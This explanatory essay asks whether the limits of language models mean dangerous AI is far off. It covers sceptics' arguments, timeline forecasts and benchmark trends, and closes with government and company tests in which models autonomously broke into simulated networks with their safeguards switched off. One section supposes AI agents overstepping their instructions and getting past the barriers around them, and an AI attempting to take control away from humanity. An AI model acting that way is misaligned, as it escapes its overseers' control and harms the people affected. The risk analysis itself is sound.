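# Do the limits of language models mean that dangerous AI is decades away?

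## The argument and its terms

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks, programs built from billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train mainly to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. Their rapid improvement since 2022 is the main reason why many people now think that AI could soon match human beings at intellectual work, and that it could then cause a catastrophe. Plenty of AI researchers doubt that language models will ever get that far. Some people draw a further conclusion from the doubt: if language models cannot do it, dangerous AI must be a long way off and can wait. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

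1. Scaling language models, which means training them with ever more computation and data, will not reach general intelligence.
2. So general intelligence needs a new paradigm, a different basic way of building AI.
3. So dangerous AI is decades away.
4. So there is no need to prepare for it now.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do or learn nearly all the intellectual work people do, though some writers use a stricter or looser definition. Dangerous AI is AI able to cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Most writers who discuss this argument have loss of control in mind.

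Step 2 nearly follows from step 1 by logic alone, but the later steps need more premises. If bigger language models will not reach general intelligence and people get there anyway, something besides bigger language models must have made it possible. The claim that dangerous AI is decades away also depends on a system having to be generally intelligent to be dangerous, and on a new way of building AI taking decades to find and develop. The claim that there is no need to prepare depends on preparation taking much less time than the danger takes to arrive. These premises are easy to overlook because most of the debate is about step 1.

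### Who makes the argument

Step 1 has mainstream support. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Gary Marcus (2025), a cognitive scientist and leading sceptic, wrote that hopes of language models bringing AGI close had collapsed. As part of his evidence, he cites the opinion of Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, that AGI is a decade away, which is much sooner than "decades".

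Yarrow Bouchard went further in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about AI. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, using a demanding definition under which the system must match people in reliability, creativity, coping with new problems, and learning from few examples. Most of the post is a case for step 1. Bouchard argued that benchmarks reward memorising, that companies get little return from the technology, and that training data will run short. This evidence concerns models of 2025 and earlier. Steps 2 and 3 take up a few lines near the end, where Bouchard said that a paradigm beyond language models will come eventually, though nobody knows when, and that even if somebody found it soon, it would be extremely unlikely to go from conception to working AGI in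 seven years.

That claim is narrower than "decades", and Bouchard gave little reason for it beyond an intuition about the pace of AI research, even when a commenter pressed the point. Bouchard also told the commenter that how far ahead people should prepare is a separate question, on which Bouchard took no position in the post. So the post contains steps 1 and 2 and a seven-year version of step 3.

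The whole chain of argument is found only in the writing of people who reject it. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher and also Bouchard's commenter, complained that readers kept treating "language models will stall" as proof that worry about AI was foolish. He gave two examples. Venkatesh Rao had argued that a language model trained on internet text will not become a powerful agent, whereas an AI with a robot body might. Rao treated this as settling the matter, although people could obviously go on to build the robot. By Byrnes's account, Sarah Constantin accepted that AGI is possible and would by default kill everyone, and disputed only that it would come soon and through scaling, yet she called her post "Why I am not an AI doomer".

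In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander summarized the argument that language models can never be AGI, that a new paradigm is needed, and that AGI is therefore too distant to worry about. He called it a popular objection and said that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true.

An opponent's summary of a view can be unfair to it, and these examples do not all make the same claim. Rao did not address dates, and the economics writer Noah Smith mostly didn't either. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, published in Noahpinion, Smith pointed out that people developed their fears about AI by thinking about AGI, and that language models are not AGI. That is a fair reply to somebody who fears language models, but it does not apply to whatever comes after them. Constantin and Bouchard made the more interesting claim,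 which is about timing.

### Language models, scaling and paradigms

Developers begin training a language model with a network whose numbers (its parameters) are random. They run enormous quantities of text through it in short pieces and have it predict each next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct pieces more probable. After trillions of pieces, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. To do this, it must have picked up grammar, many facts and some patterns of reasoning. This stage is called pre-training. Post-training follows, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refining a model for specific tasks after the initial training. In one form, people compare answers, and developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer. In another, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts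 mathematics or programming problems that a computer can mark, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser. People usually use "language model" loosely to mean the product of all these stages, so an argument that predicting text is not enough does not by itself apply to the systems that companies sell.

Scaling means using more parameters, text and computation while keeping the method broadly the same. Companies have been willing to spend so much on it because the results are partly predictable. As computation grows, the avoidable part of a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which developers can measure on small models and extend to large ones. The curve is roughly a power law, so each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. It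 is much harder to predict how a given fall in error will translate into useful skill. Developers also now let models use more computation while answering, and people often call that scaling too. Heise, reporting on the International AI Safety Report 2026, says that improvements come increasingly from post-training. Language models may therefore still be improving even if pre-training brings smaller gains than it used to.

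A paradigm is a basic way of building AI within which people make many improvements, but there is no fixed rule for how large a change makes a new one. Alexander's list of landmarks on the road to current models illustrates the problem. It starts with neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of units) in 1967, and modern deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, in 2010. It continues with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, training from human feedback and the first chatbots in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. He treats the list as a family tree and asks how far back AGI and language models will share an ancestor. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning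 and something else. Marcus's view requires a bigger change than LeCun's, but "we need a new paradigm" describes both. The missing piece may also be added to language models instead of replacing them. Helen Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, lists how far the current paradigm can go among the open technical disputes that matter for policy. She notes that reasoning training still brings progress, while unreliability and poor memory persist. "Successor" is a neutral word for whatever supplies what language models lack, whether it replaces them or adds to them.

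### How to read a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated kind of AI will arrive, and a careful one spreads probability over a range of years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which the forecaster sees a 10% and a 90% chance of arrival, and the range between them is the 80% interval. The mode is the most likely year, which is often much earlier than the median because AI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late.

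In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of early dates. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Newspapers would report this as "2028" or "2030", leaving out the one in ten chance he gives to a date more than about 25 years away.

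Ord's own median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, and he gives about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within five years. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said he could not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought it less likely.

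This matters for step 3, because "dangerous AI is decades away" might mean that the median is decades away or that there is almost no chance of anything sooner. A forecaster can believe the first without believing the second. If the median is twenty years out and the spread is shaped like Ord's, the chance of dangerous AI in the next five or ten years is still higher than anyone would accept for the eruption of a volcano beside their town, a comparison Ord makes. Only the second claim gives much support to waiting, and Bouchard made that kind of claim about 2032. Published forecasts vary widely in both the median and the chance of an early arrival.

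### How "long" became short

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Toner (2025) traced the change in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", published on 1 April 2025 in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought very advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years, while people with "long timelines" saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. By 2025, as Ord restates her point, many firm believers in long timelines were saying ten or twenty years. Short timelines had come to mean something like the forecast of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in early 2025 expected AI comparable to a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

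So two people can agree on the dates and disagree on whether to call the timeline long. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045, and Ord uses him as the example of a long timeline. Twenty years earlier, a forecast of "about twenty years" would have put him among those alarmed about AI.

This creates a risk of error in step 4. In the old debate, a timeline of "ten or twenty years" was a reason to start preparing at once, because safety research, international agreements and security at AI companies might take that long to put in place. Some people now treat the same timeline as a reason for calm, though nobody has shown that the preparations have become faster. Step 3 is better tested with a fixed definition, under which a timeline is long if dangerous AI is probably at least two decades away. Today that puts the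 median after the middle of the 2040s.

Toner's account covers a fairly small group of people. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the shift had happened among people Toner knew in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon take their jobs. The physicists may not have followed AI closely, but the reader also said that people in AI may not know what physicists do all day.

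### Doubting language models without doubting danger

Byrnes accepts step 1, though he does not claim to be certain of it. He thinks it unlikely that language models will lead to transformative AI, his term for AI that would radically change the world. But he is sure that such AI will come, because it must eventually be possible to run the brain's methods on computer chips, many times faster and in vast numbers of copies. His worry comes from that prospect and has little to do with chatbots. He says he would be slightly less worried if language models were enough to produce transformative AI.

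In 2023 he felt safe about that year and probably the next, and increasingly unsure after that. The field had changed beyond recognition in ten or twenty years, and another ten or twenty would be ample time for people to invent, refine and scale methods that did not yet exist. In the 2025 exchange with Bouchard he gave a median for AGI somewhat later than 2032, an estimate he reached without counting on language models. It falls well short of certainty that danger is near, but it is also much too early to count as "decades away" in any reassuring sense.

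In an update of June 2026, he makes his version of step 1 more exact and regrets the word "plateau". Language models, he now says, may keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. Chess engines, for example, keep getting stronger but threaten nobody, because all they do is play chess. Sceptics of this kind can accept each new benchmark record without giving up their claim, but the claim becomes harder to test.

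Step 4 can fail even if step 3 holds. Byrnes thinks people should work on safety now even if they knew the danger was many decades off. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues against confidence that AGI will come within ten years. He does so because he wants to reduce the risk, and he thinks people working on that put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes early. In his view, a later date changes which preparations are worth making.

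### The judgements in between

Someone who grants step 1 still has to make a series of judgements before a date for dangerous AI comes out at the other end:

1. What the limit is, and how good the evidence for it is. It might belong to the transformer, to training on text, or to something deeper, and a different successor would follow in each case.
2. Whether the danger depends on general intelligence at all. A system well short of it might still help people to cause a catastrophe, or get out of control.
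3. How long it takes to find the key idea of a successor, the search time. Alexander, going by the gaps between past breakthroughs, arrives at one chance in four within three to five years.
4. Who pays for that search, and whether they would go on paying if language models disappointed investors.
5. Whether language models, whatever their limits, make the researchers looking for a successor faster.
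6. How much of the computing power, people, data and software built for language models a successor could use, which is the carry-over.
7. How many years lie between the key idea and a system that is dangerous, the development time. Bouchard and Byrnes disagree most sharply here.
8. How these uncertainties combine into one spread of probability over years, including the chance that step 1 is wrong.

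## What the limit claim says, and how well it is supported

People use "language models won't get there" to make at least four different claims. Each implies that a different amount of work remains to build a successor, so a forecast has to start from the right one.

### Four claims

The mildest claim is that pre-training larger networks to predict more text will not produce general intelligence, and that developers will have to add something. Few people in the industry now dispute this. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus recalls that Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, conceded the point in November 2024 and suggested there might be new scaling laws for the computation that models use while answering. Companies were already adding that computation, along with reinforcement learning. So the mild claim is probably true, but companies have already made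 the change it describes, and it is no reason to expect a delay.

A stronger claim is that no system with a language model at its core will reach general intelligence, whatever training, memory and tools developers add. If that is true, researchers will have to find a different core for general intelligence. An even stronger claim is that no deep network of any kind will reach it, in which case much of what the field has learned since 2010 would be of limited use.

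The remaining claim is that language models might be able to reach general intelligence in principle, but the world would run out of data or computation first. Epoch AI's median estimate was that developers will have used up the available training data by 2028. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, discusses costs in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), which he published a week before he joined Anthropic. He puts the most expensive training run of 2019 at a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later at a few tens of millions. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost to tens of billions. But a shortage of data or computation would hold back a successor to language models only if the successor needed as much of them as language models do.

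Byrnes makes a similar distinction. Some sceptics have a theory of what powerful AI requires and think language models lack it. Others are unimpressed by current models and expect data or computation to run out before the models become good enough.

One of his readers pointed out that the term "language model" also combines the network design with the training. Somebody might believe that the present setup will fail at any size, that a transformer trained on text will fail but one trained differently might succeed, or that a language model built as a transformer will fail but one with another design might succeed. Researchers would look for alternatives in different places depending on which of these they believed.

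### Byrnes's categories and the word "plateau"

Byrnes drew a diagram of six categories, A to F, for what transformative AI might eventually look like. A and B are language models themselves, and he associates A with the slogan that scale is all you need. C is much broader and includes many designs that he says have never occurred to him. D and E lie outside C. His notes suggest that D uses deep networks and E does not, since he puts the brain's methods in E and says that the brain's networks are not "deep". He gives F negligible weight. *Summaries of top forum posts* (2023), a digest of online discussions from that spring, paraphrases the start of the list as a language model, then something similar to a language model or involving one.

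He uses "LLM plateau-ist" to mean someone who expects A and B, and usually C as well, to stall before they transform the world. He is one himself, though he is nervous about ruling out C because it is so broad. He thinks E is the most likely and suspects he may be the only full-time researcher on AI risk who does. A footnote offers a weaker version, in which language models need not stall, only slow down so much that some other method transforms the world first.

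His regret about the word "plateau" affects how to read the evidence. However strong a chess engine became, it would stay at 50% on an exam that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, so whether it has plateaued depends on what is in the exam. Evidence that language models keep improving therefore doesn't refute him unless they are improving at the abilities he thinks they lack.

That would be easier to judge if he had fully described those abilities. He deliberately withholds some of his reasons because he thinks they might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. This is consistent with his other beliefs, but nobody else can check an argument he hasn't published.

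### What the sceptics think is missing

Marcus has argued for nearly thirty years that neural networks cope badly with distribution shift, meaning cases that differ systematically from their training data. *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025) cites a paper from Apple that tested reasoning models on puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, the model did no better after the researchers told it the method for solving the puzzle. The Apple paper came out in June 2025, four months before Marcus wrote, so the result counts only against the models of that time. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reports that Marcus was still disputing that the newest model amounted to AGI.

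Marcus also reports that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thanked him in September 2025 for his criticism of language models and agreed with it. But Marcus, Sutton and LeCun propose different remedies. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Sutton wants systems that have goals and learn from the results of their own actions, whereas a language model learns from text that people wrote. LeCun wants a network that learns how the world behaves and uses this to plan. He was still saying in September 2026 that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy).

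François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, stresses the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem from a few examples, and he designed the ARC puzzles to test it. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* recounts a June 2024 interview in which he doubted that language models alone, or scaling, would solve those puzzles, though he said experiments would have to settle the matter. He proposed having a neural network guide a search through possible programs.

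Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning is far more central to human thought than to language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects superintelligence to come from a very different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI.

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI risk, argues in the forecast *A Bear Case* (2025) that models have memorised very many templates and can solve problems close to them, but go wrong on tasks far from any template. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, while a language model may do the first very well and fail at the second. Ruthenis leaves open whether the remedy is a slight change to the design of language models or something completely new.

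| Who | What is missing | What that calls for | Date of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A learned model of how the world behaves, for use in planning | A new kind of model, still a deep network | September 2026 |
| Marcus | Coping with cases unlike the training data | An addition: symbols and rules alongside networks | October 2025 |
| Chollet | Solving unfamiliar problems from few examples | An addition: a search through programs | June 2024 |
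| Sutton | Goals, and learning from one's own actions | A new kind of learning | September 2025 |
| Byrnes | Reinforcement learning at the centre, and things he won't publish | A new kind of learning, probably in a new kind of network | June 2026 |
| Ruthenis | Staying on course far from familiar problems | Undecided: a small change or a new design | March 2025 |

The six well-informed doubters agree that the present recipe is incomplete, but they do not all make the same claim. Chollet's and Marcus's additions could be built on top of a language model, whereas Byrnes would start again. Their statements also span more than two years, during which the models changed a great deal.

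### What the AAAI survey asked

The figure people quote most often in support of a limit is the 76% of researchers in the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Some quote it as a finding that three quarters of experts don't think language models will lead to AGI, but the actual question was about scaling up "current AI approaches".

"Current approaches" covers more than language models. Someone who doubts that all of them together will scale to AGI presumably also doubts that language models will, so the popular version is a fair inference in this respect. But "scaling up" means doing more of the same. A researcher who expects AGI to be a language model with a better memory and a new way of learning could also have answered "unlikely", because those changes are not scaling. The survey doesn't distinguish that researcher from one who, like Byrnes,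 would abandon language models.

The 76% is therefore good evidence for the mild claim and weak evidence for the stronger ones. It is not evidence about dates, because a respondent could think both that scaling will fail and that the missing piece is two years away. The association published the result in 2025, so none of the respondents had seen the models of 2026.

### The evidence against a near limit

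Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released a third series of its ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out by experimenting what its actions do and what counts as winning. This tests something close to what Chollet thought was missing. People can solve every environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026, revised April) reports that the best score by a leading model at release was 0.5%. In September 2026 the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7%.

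Those two figures are comparable because the foundation used its standard harness, the software that presents the game to a model and controls how much of its earlier moves the model can still see. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the record of earlier moves. The network was the same, so the 37-point gain came from managing that record better. Part of the model's apparent failure was therefore a memory problem that ordinary software could fix.

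The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models had reached a limit on unfamiliar problems. It doesn't show that they are generally intelligent, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that. The environments are small, a computer can score them, and companies can train on similar games once they know what the test is like. Still, a sceptic who predicted in March that language models would not pass this test would have been wrong by the autumn.

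METR, a research organisation, provides a different kind of evidence by measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and estimates how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In that analysis, the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months for the horizon at 80% success.

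METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. So the trend had not slowed by the time models reached the limit of reliable measurement, and this source doesn't show what happened afterwards.

Before METR's tests ran out, Ruthenis objected that their tasks come with clean instructions and a tidy set-up in which the correct solution is also the easiest thing to do, while real work is messier. This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for two days. But it doesn't explain the growth well, because the early models were tested on the same tidy tasks and still failed at anything longer than a few minutes.

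Ruthenis also predicted that new generations of models would bring small improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks, and that longer reasoning would probably not lead to mathematics being solved. Ruthenis conceded that if mathematics were solved, the other predictions might no longer hold. Mathematics hasn't quite been solved, but it is closer than the forecast suggested. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, after Epoch had removed faulty problems, according to QbitAI (September 2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many include computer-checked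 proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors.

The record of people who drew a line and then watched models cross it is long. Carlini is one of them. In 2021 he was fairly certain that training on text prediction could not produce coherent answers of more than a few paragraphs, and he was wrong. He lists the lines that other people draw and notes how each was faring by March 2025:

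- Models can't learn from a few examples. By then, an OpenAI model had solved ARC puzzles that gave fewer than four, at great expense.
- Models can't outdo their training data. Researchers had trained one on chess games by weak players, and it played better than any of them.
- Models can think only a fixed number of steps ahead. They can now write out as many intermediate steps as they need before answering.
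- Models can't produce new knowledge. Carlini thought this one might hold, but he found it hard to state exactly, since most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem.

The manuscripts of October 2026 also cast doubt on the last line. Carlini argues that models keep crossing these lines because the lines were never laws of nature. Physics explains why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers, but no comparable theory exists for language models. He still believes some obstacle will get in the way of continued exponential progress, though he says he has no idea what it is. He advises anyone who believes in a limit to write down a specific line in advance and agree to change their mind if models cross it.

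Forecasters as a group have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Repeated errors in one direction are a reason to doubt the method behind the forecasts. But a person can underestimate progress on many benchmarks and still be right that language models lack some other ability, as Byrnes's chess comparison shows.

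### The evidence for a limit

The abilities for which sceptics have the best case are ones that the benchmarks above barely touch.

One is learning on the job. A new employee gets better over months, and what they learn stays with them. A language model can take in new information within a conversation or keep notes in a file, but its parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that no amount of such note-taking can replace true continual learning, and quotes Byrnes as believing that developers can't turn post-training into it either. Neither gives a proof. The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that good notes can help a lot in a short game, but no test comes close to the length of a six-month job. METR's ceiling of 16 hours prevents anyone from showing whether there is a limit here.

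Reliability is another possible limit. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which half of a model's attempts fail. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. But unreliability may not be the kind of limit that step 1 of the argument requires. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 99%, the model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If *p* is 99.9%, the task can be about 693 steps long. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. This calculation is crude, since agents can correct some of their mistakes,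 but it shows how a steadily improving system can fail at most long tasks until quite late. Sceptics need a reason to think the error rate will stop falling, beyond the fact that models make errors today.

The limit claim has better support on the third ability, judging work that a computer can't mark. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which answers are correct. A proof checker or a set of software tests can easily do this millions of times, but nothing comparable exists for a choice of research topic, a business strategy or a history essay. Developers can use another model as the judge, but Ruthenis expects this to bring a one-off gain and no continuing improvement. *A Bear Case* predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over much beyond fields where answers are easy to check.

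Most of the spectacular results of 2026 fit that prediction. Games have scores, and a computer can check a formal proof. Where human judgement had to decide, the results were worse: Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had posed them rejected both answers. Two cases are very few. Ruthenis had also warned that reports of AI discoveries often leave out the scientists who chose a promising problem. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with the model, according to The New York Times (September 2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

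Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both rely on automatic marking because it is inexpensive, so most tests are in the fields where language models should do best. The shortage of good results elsewhere therefore partly reflects a shortage of tests. This pattern fits Ruthenis's view, but it would also appear if models were improving everywhere and people measured the improvement only where measuring is easy. Telling these explanations apart would take many more studies in which experts judge work without knowing who or what produced it.

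### When the definition moves

Suppose a company announces AGI next year, and the system is a transformer trained on text, with a great deal of reinforcement learning and a new kind of memory. Someone who had said that language models would never reach AGI could accurately reply that this system isn't a language model, because language models have no such memory. The original claim would still stand, but it would not have helped anyone predict when AGI would arrive.

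A limit claim of this kind has already been tested on a small scale. In 2024 Chollet doubted that language models alone would solve his first set of puzzles. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on it at 52 cents a puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Chollet was right if "language model" means a text predictor, since the newer system also learned through reinforcement to reason at length before answering, but he was wrong within two years if it means the products that companies sell under that name. The choice of definition doesn't change how fast the score rose.

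Byrnes's case shows the same drift. In 2023 he remarked that language models had succeeded largely by giving up on reinforcement learning, except as an optional last step, and he thought dangerous AI would need it. Developers have since made it a main part of training. He doesn't think this is the kind he meant, because reinforcement learning plays a much more central role in the brain. He may be right, but a critic could fairly ask how much reinforcement learning would be enough.

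To his credit, he has since made his claim more precise. When a critic complained in June 2026 that nobody expected AGI from pure text prediction anyway, he answered that "language model" now plainly includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and that he was predicting failure for systems with far more of it. He also accepted that LeCun, Sutton and Marcus were on his side. This version of the claim could prove false, which makes it useful to a forecaster. If it is true, the companies' main plan will fail and somebody will have to find another.

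Ruthenis claims much less. In *A Bear Case*, even a slight change to the design of language models would count as a different approach, so the limit is compatible with an existing company building AGI from a modified transformer. Ruthenis accordingly put AGI 5 to 15 years away, with few important ideas still to find.

Readers of that post argued about what could change its author's mind. One complained that any model able to pass the proposed tests would practically be AGI already. Another defended the tests because people have often been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence, as many once were about chess. The same reader accepted that people who hold the post's view may get no warning of AGI until it is almost there. If the limit can be disproved only at the last moment, it is a poor basis for deciding that there is plenty of time.

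## Whether danger needs general intelligence

Even if the sceptics are right that language models will never reach general intelligence, dangerous AI is far off only if nothing short of general intelligence is dangerous. Step 3 depends on this premise, which people who make the argument seldom state. If the premise is false, a successor to language models could be fifty years away, and a language model that fails most tests of general intelligence could still be dangerous next year.

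It isn't obvious that an AI needs general intelligence to be dangerous. Computer worms with no intelligence have shut down hospitals and factories. The chess engines in Byrnes's example are harmless because chess is harmless, but a program that good at breaking into computers would be dangerous. Most of the older worry about AI, though, concerns a system that outwits humanity as a whole, and that does seem to require general intelligence.

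Whether AI needs general intelligence to be dangerous depends on the kind of danger. People may use AI to do harm. AI agents, models that act through tools with little supervision, may do harm that nobody asked for. Or AI may permanently take control away from humanity. The abilities that language models lack matter more for some of these dangers than for others, because in some cases people may supply them.

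A criminal who uses a model supplies the goal, picks the targets and remembers what went wrong in earlier attempts. The model only has to be good at the part the criminal can't do or pay for. So misuse requires the model to be skilled in one dangerous field, but the model can lack almost every other ability.

Operators give an AI agent its goal and its access, but they don't intend the result when it oversteps its instructions. The agent needs enough skill to get past the barriers around it. Poor judgement about where its task ends makes it more dangerous, even though that weakness is also evidence against general intelligence.

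An AI attempting a takeover would have nobody to make up for the gaps in its abilities, and many people would be looking for them. It would have to follow a plan for months or years, learn from setbacks and cope with situations its training had not covered. These are much the same abilities that sceptics think language models lack.

### Breaking into computers

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence on misuse. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a model requires. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model earns that rating by meeting either of two conditions, neither of which mentions general intelligence. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is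 that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also built an attack in which just opening a file in a web browser let the attacker run commands on the computer.

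OpenAI was judging its own product by its own criteria. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside security company, agreed that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also found almost no progress in evasion, where Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra's skill at finding flaws is therefore well established, but whether it can beat the best-defended organisations is disputed.

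The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, measures something closer to a whole attack. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising break-ins. A range called The Last Ones takes 32 steps, from looking around to controlling the entire network, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the systems that run industrial machinery.

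AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI explains that people who called Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had often been looking at tests of the early version. This is awkward for forecasters, because the model's ability jumped while its name stayed the same.

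These ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. In the spring of 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have concluded no more than that.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a firm doing confidential research, with separate sections for research and administration and software that monitors the computers for attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route planted by the designers for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and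 GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The range took five months to design and build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. Some sceptics expected language models to lack these skills on unfamiliar problems.

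There is a good deal to set against this result:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No human security team was watching or responding.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords.
- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

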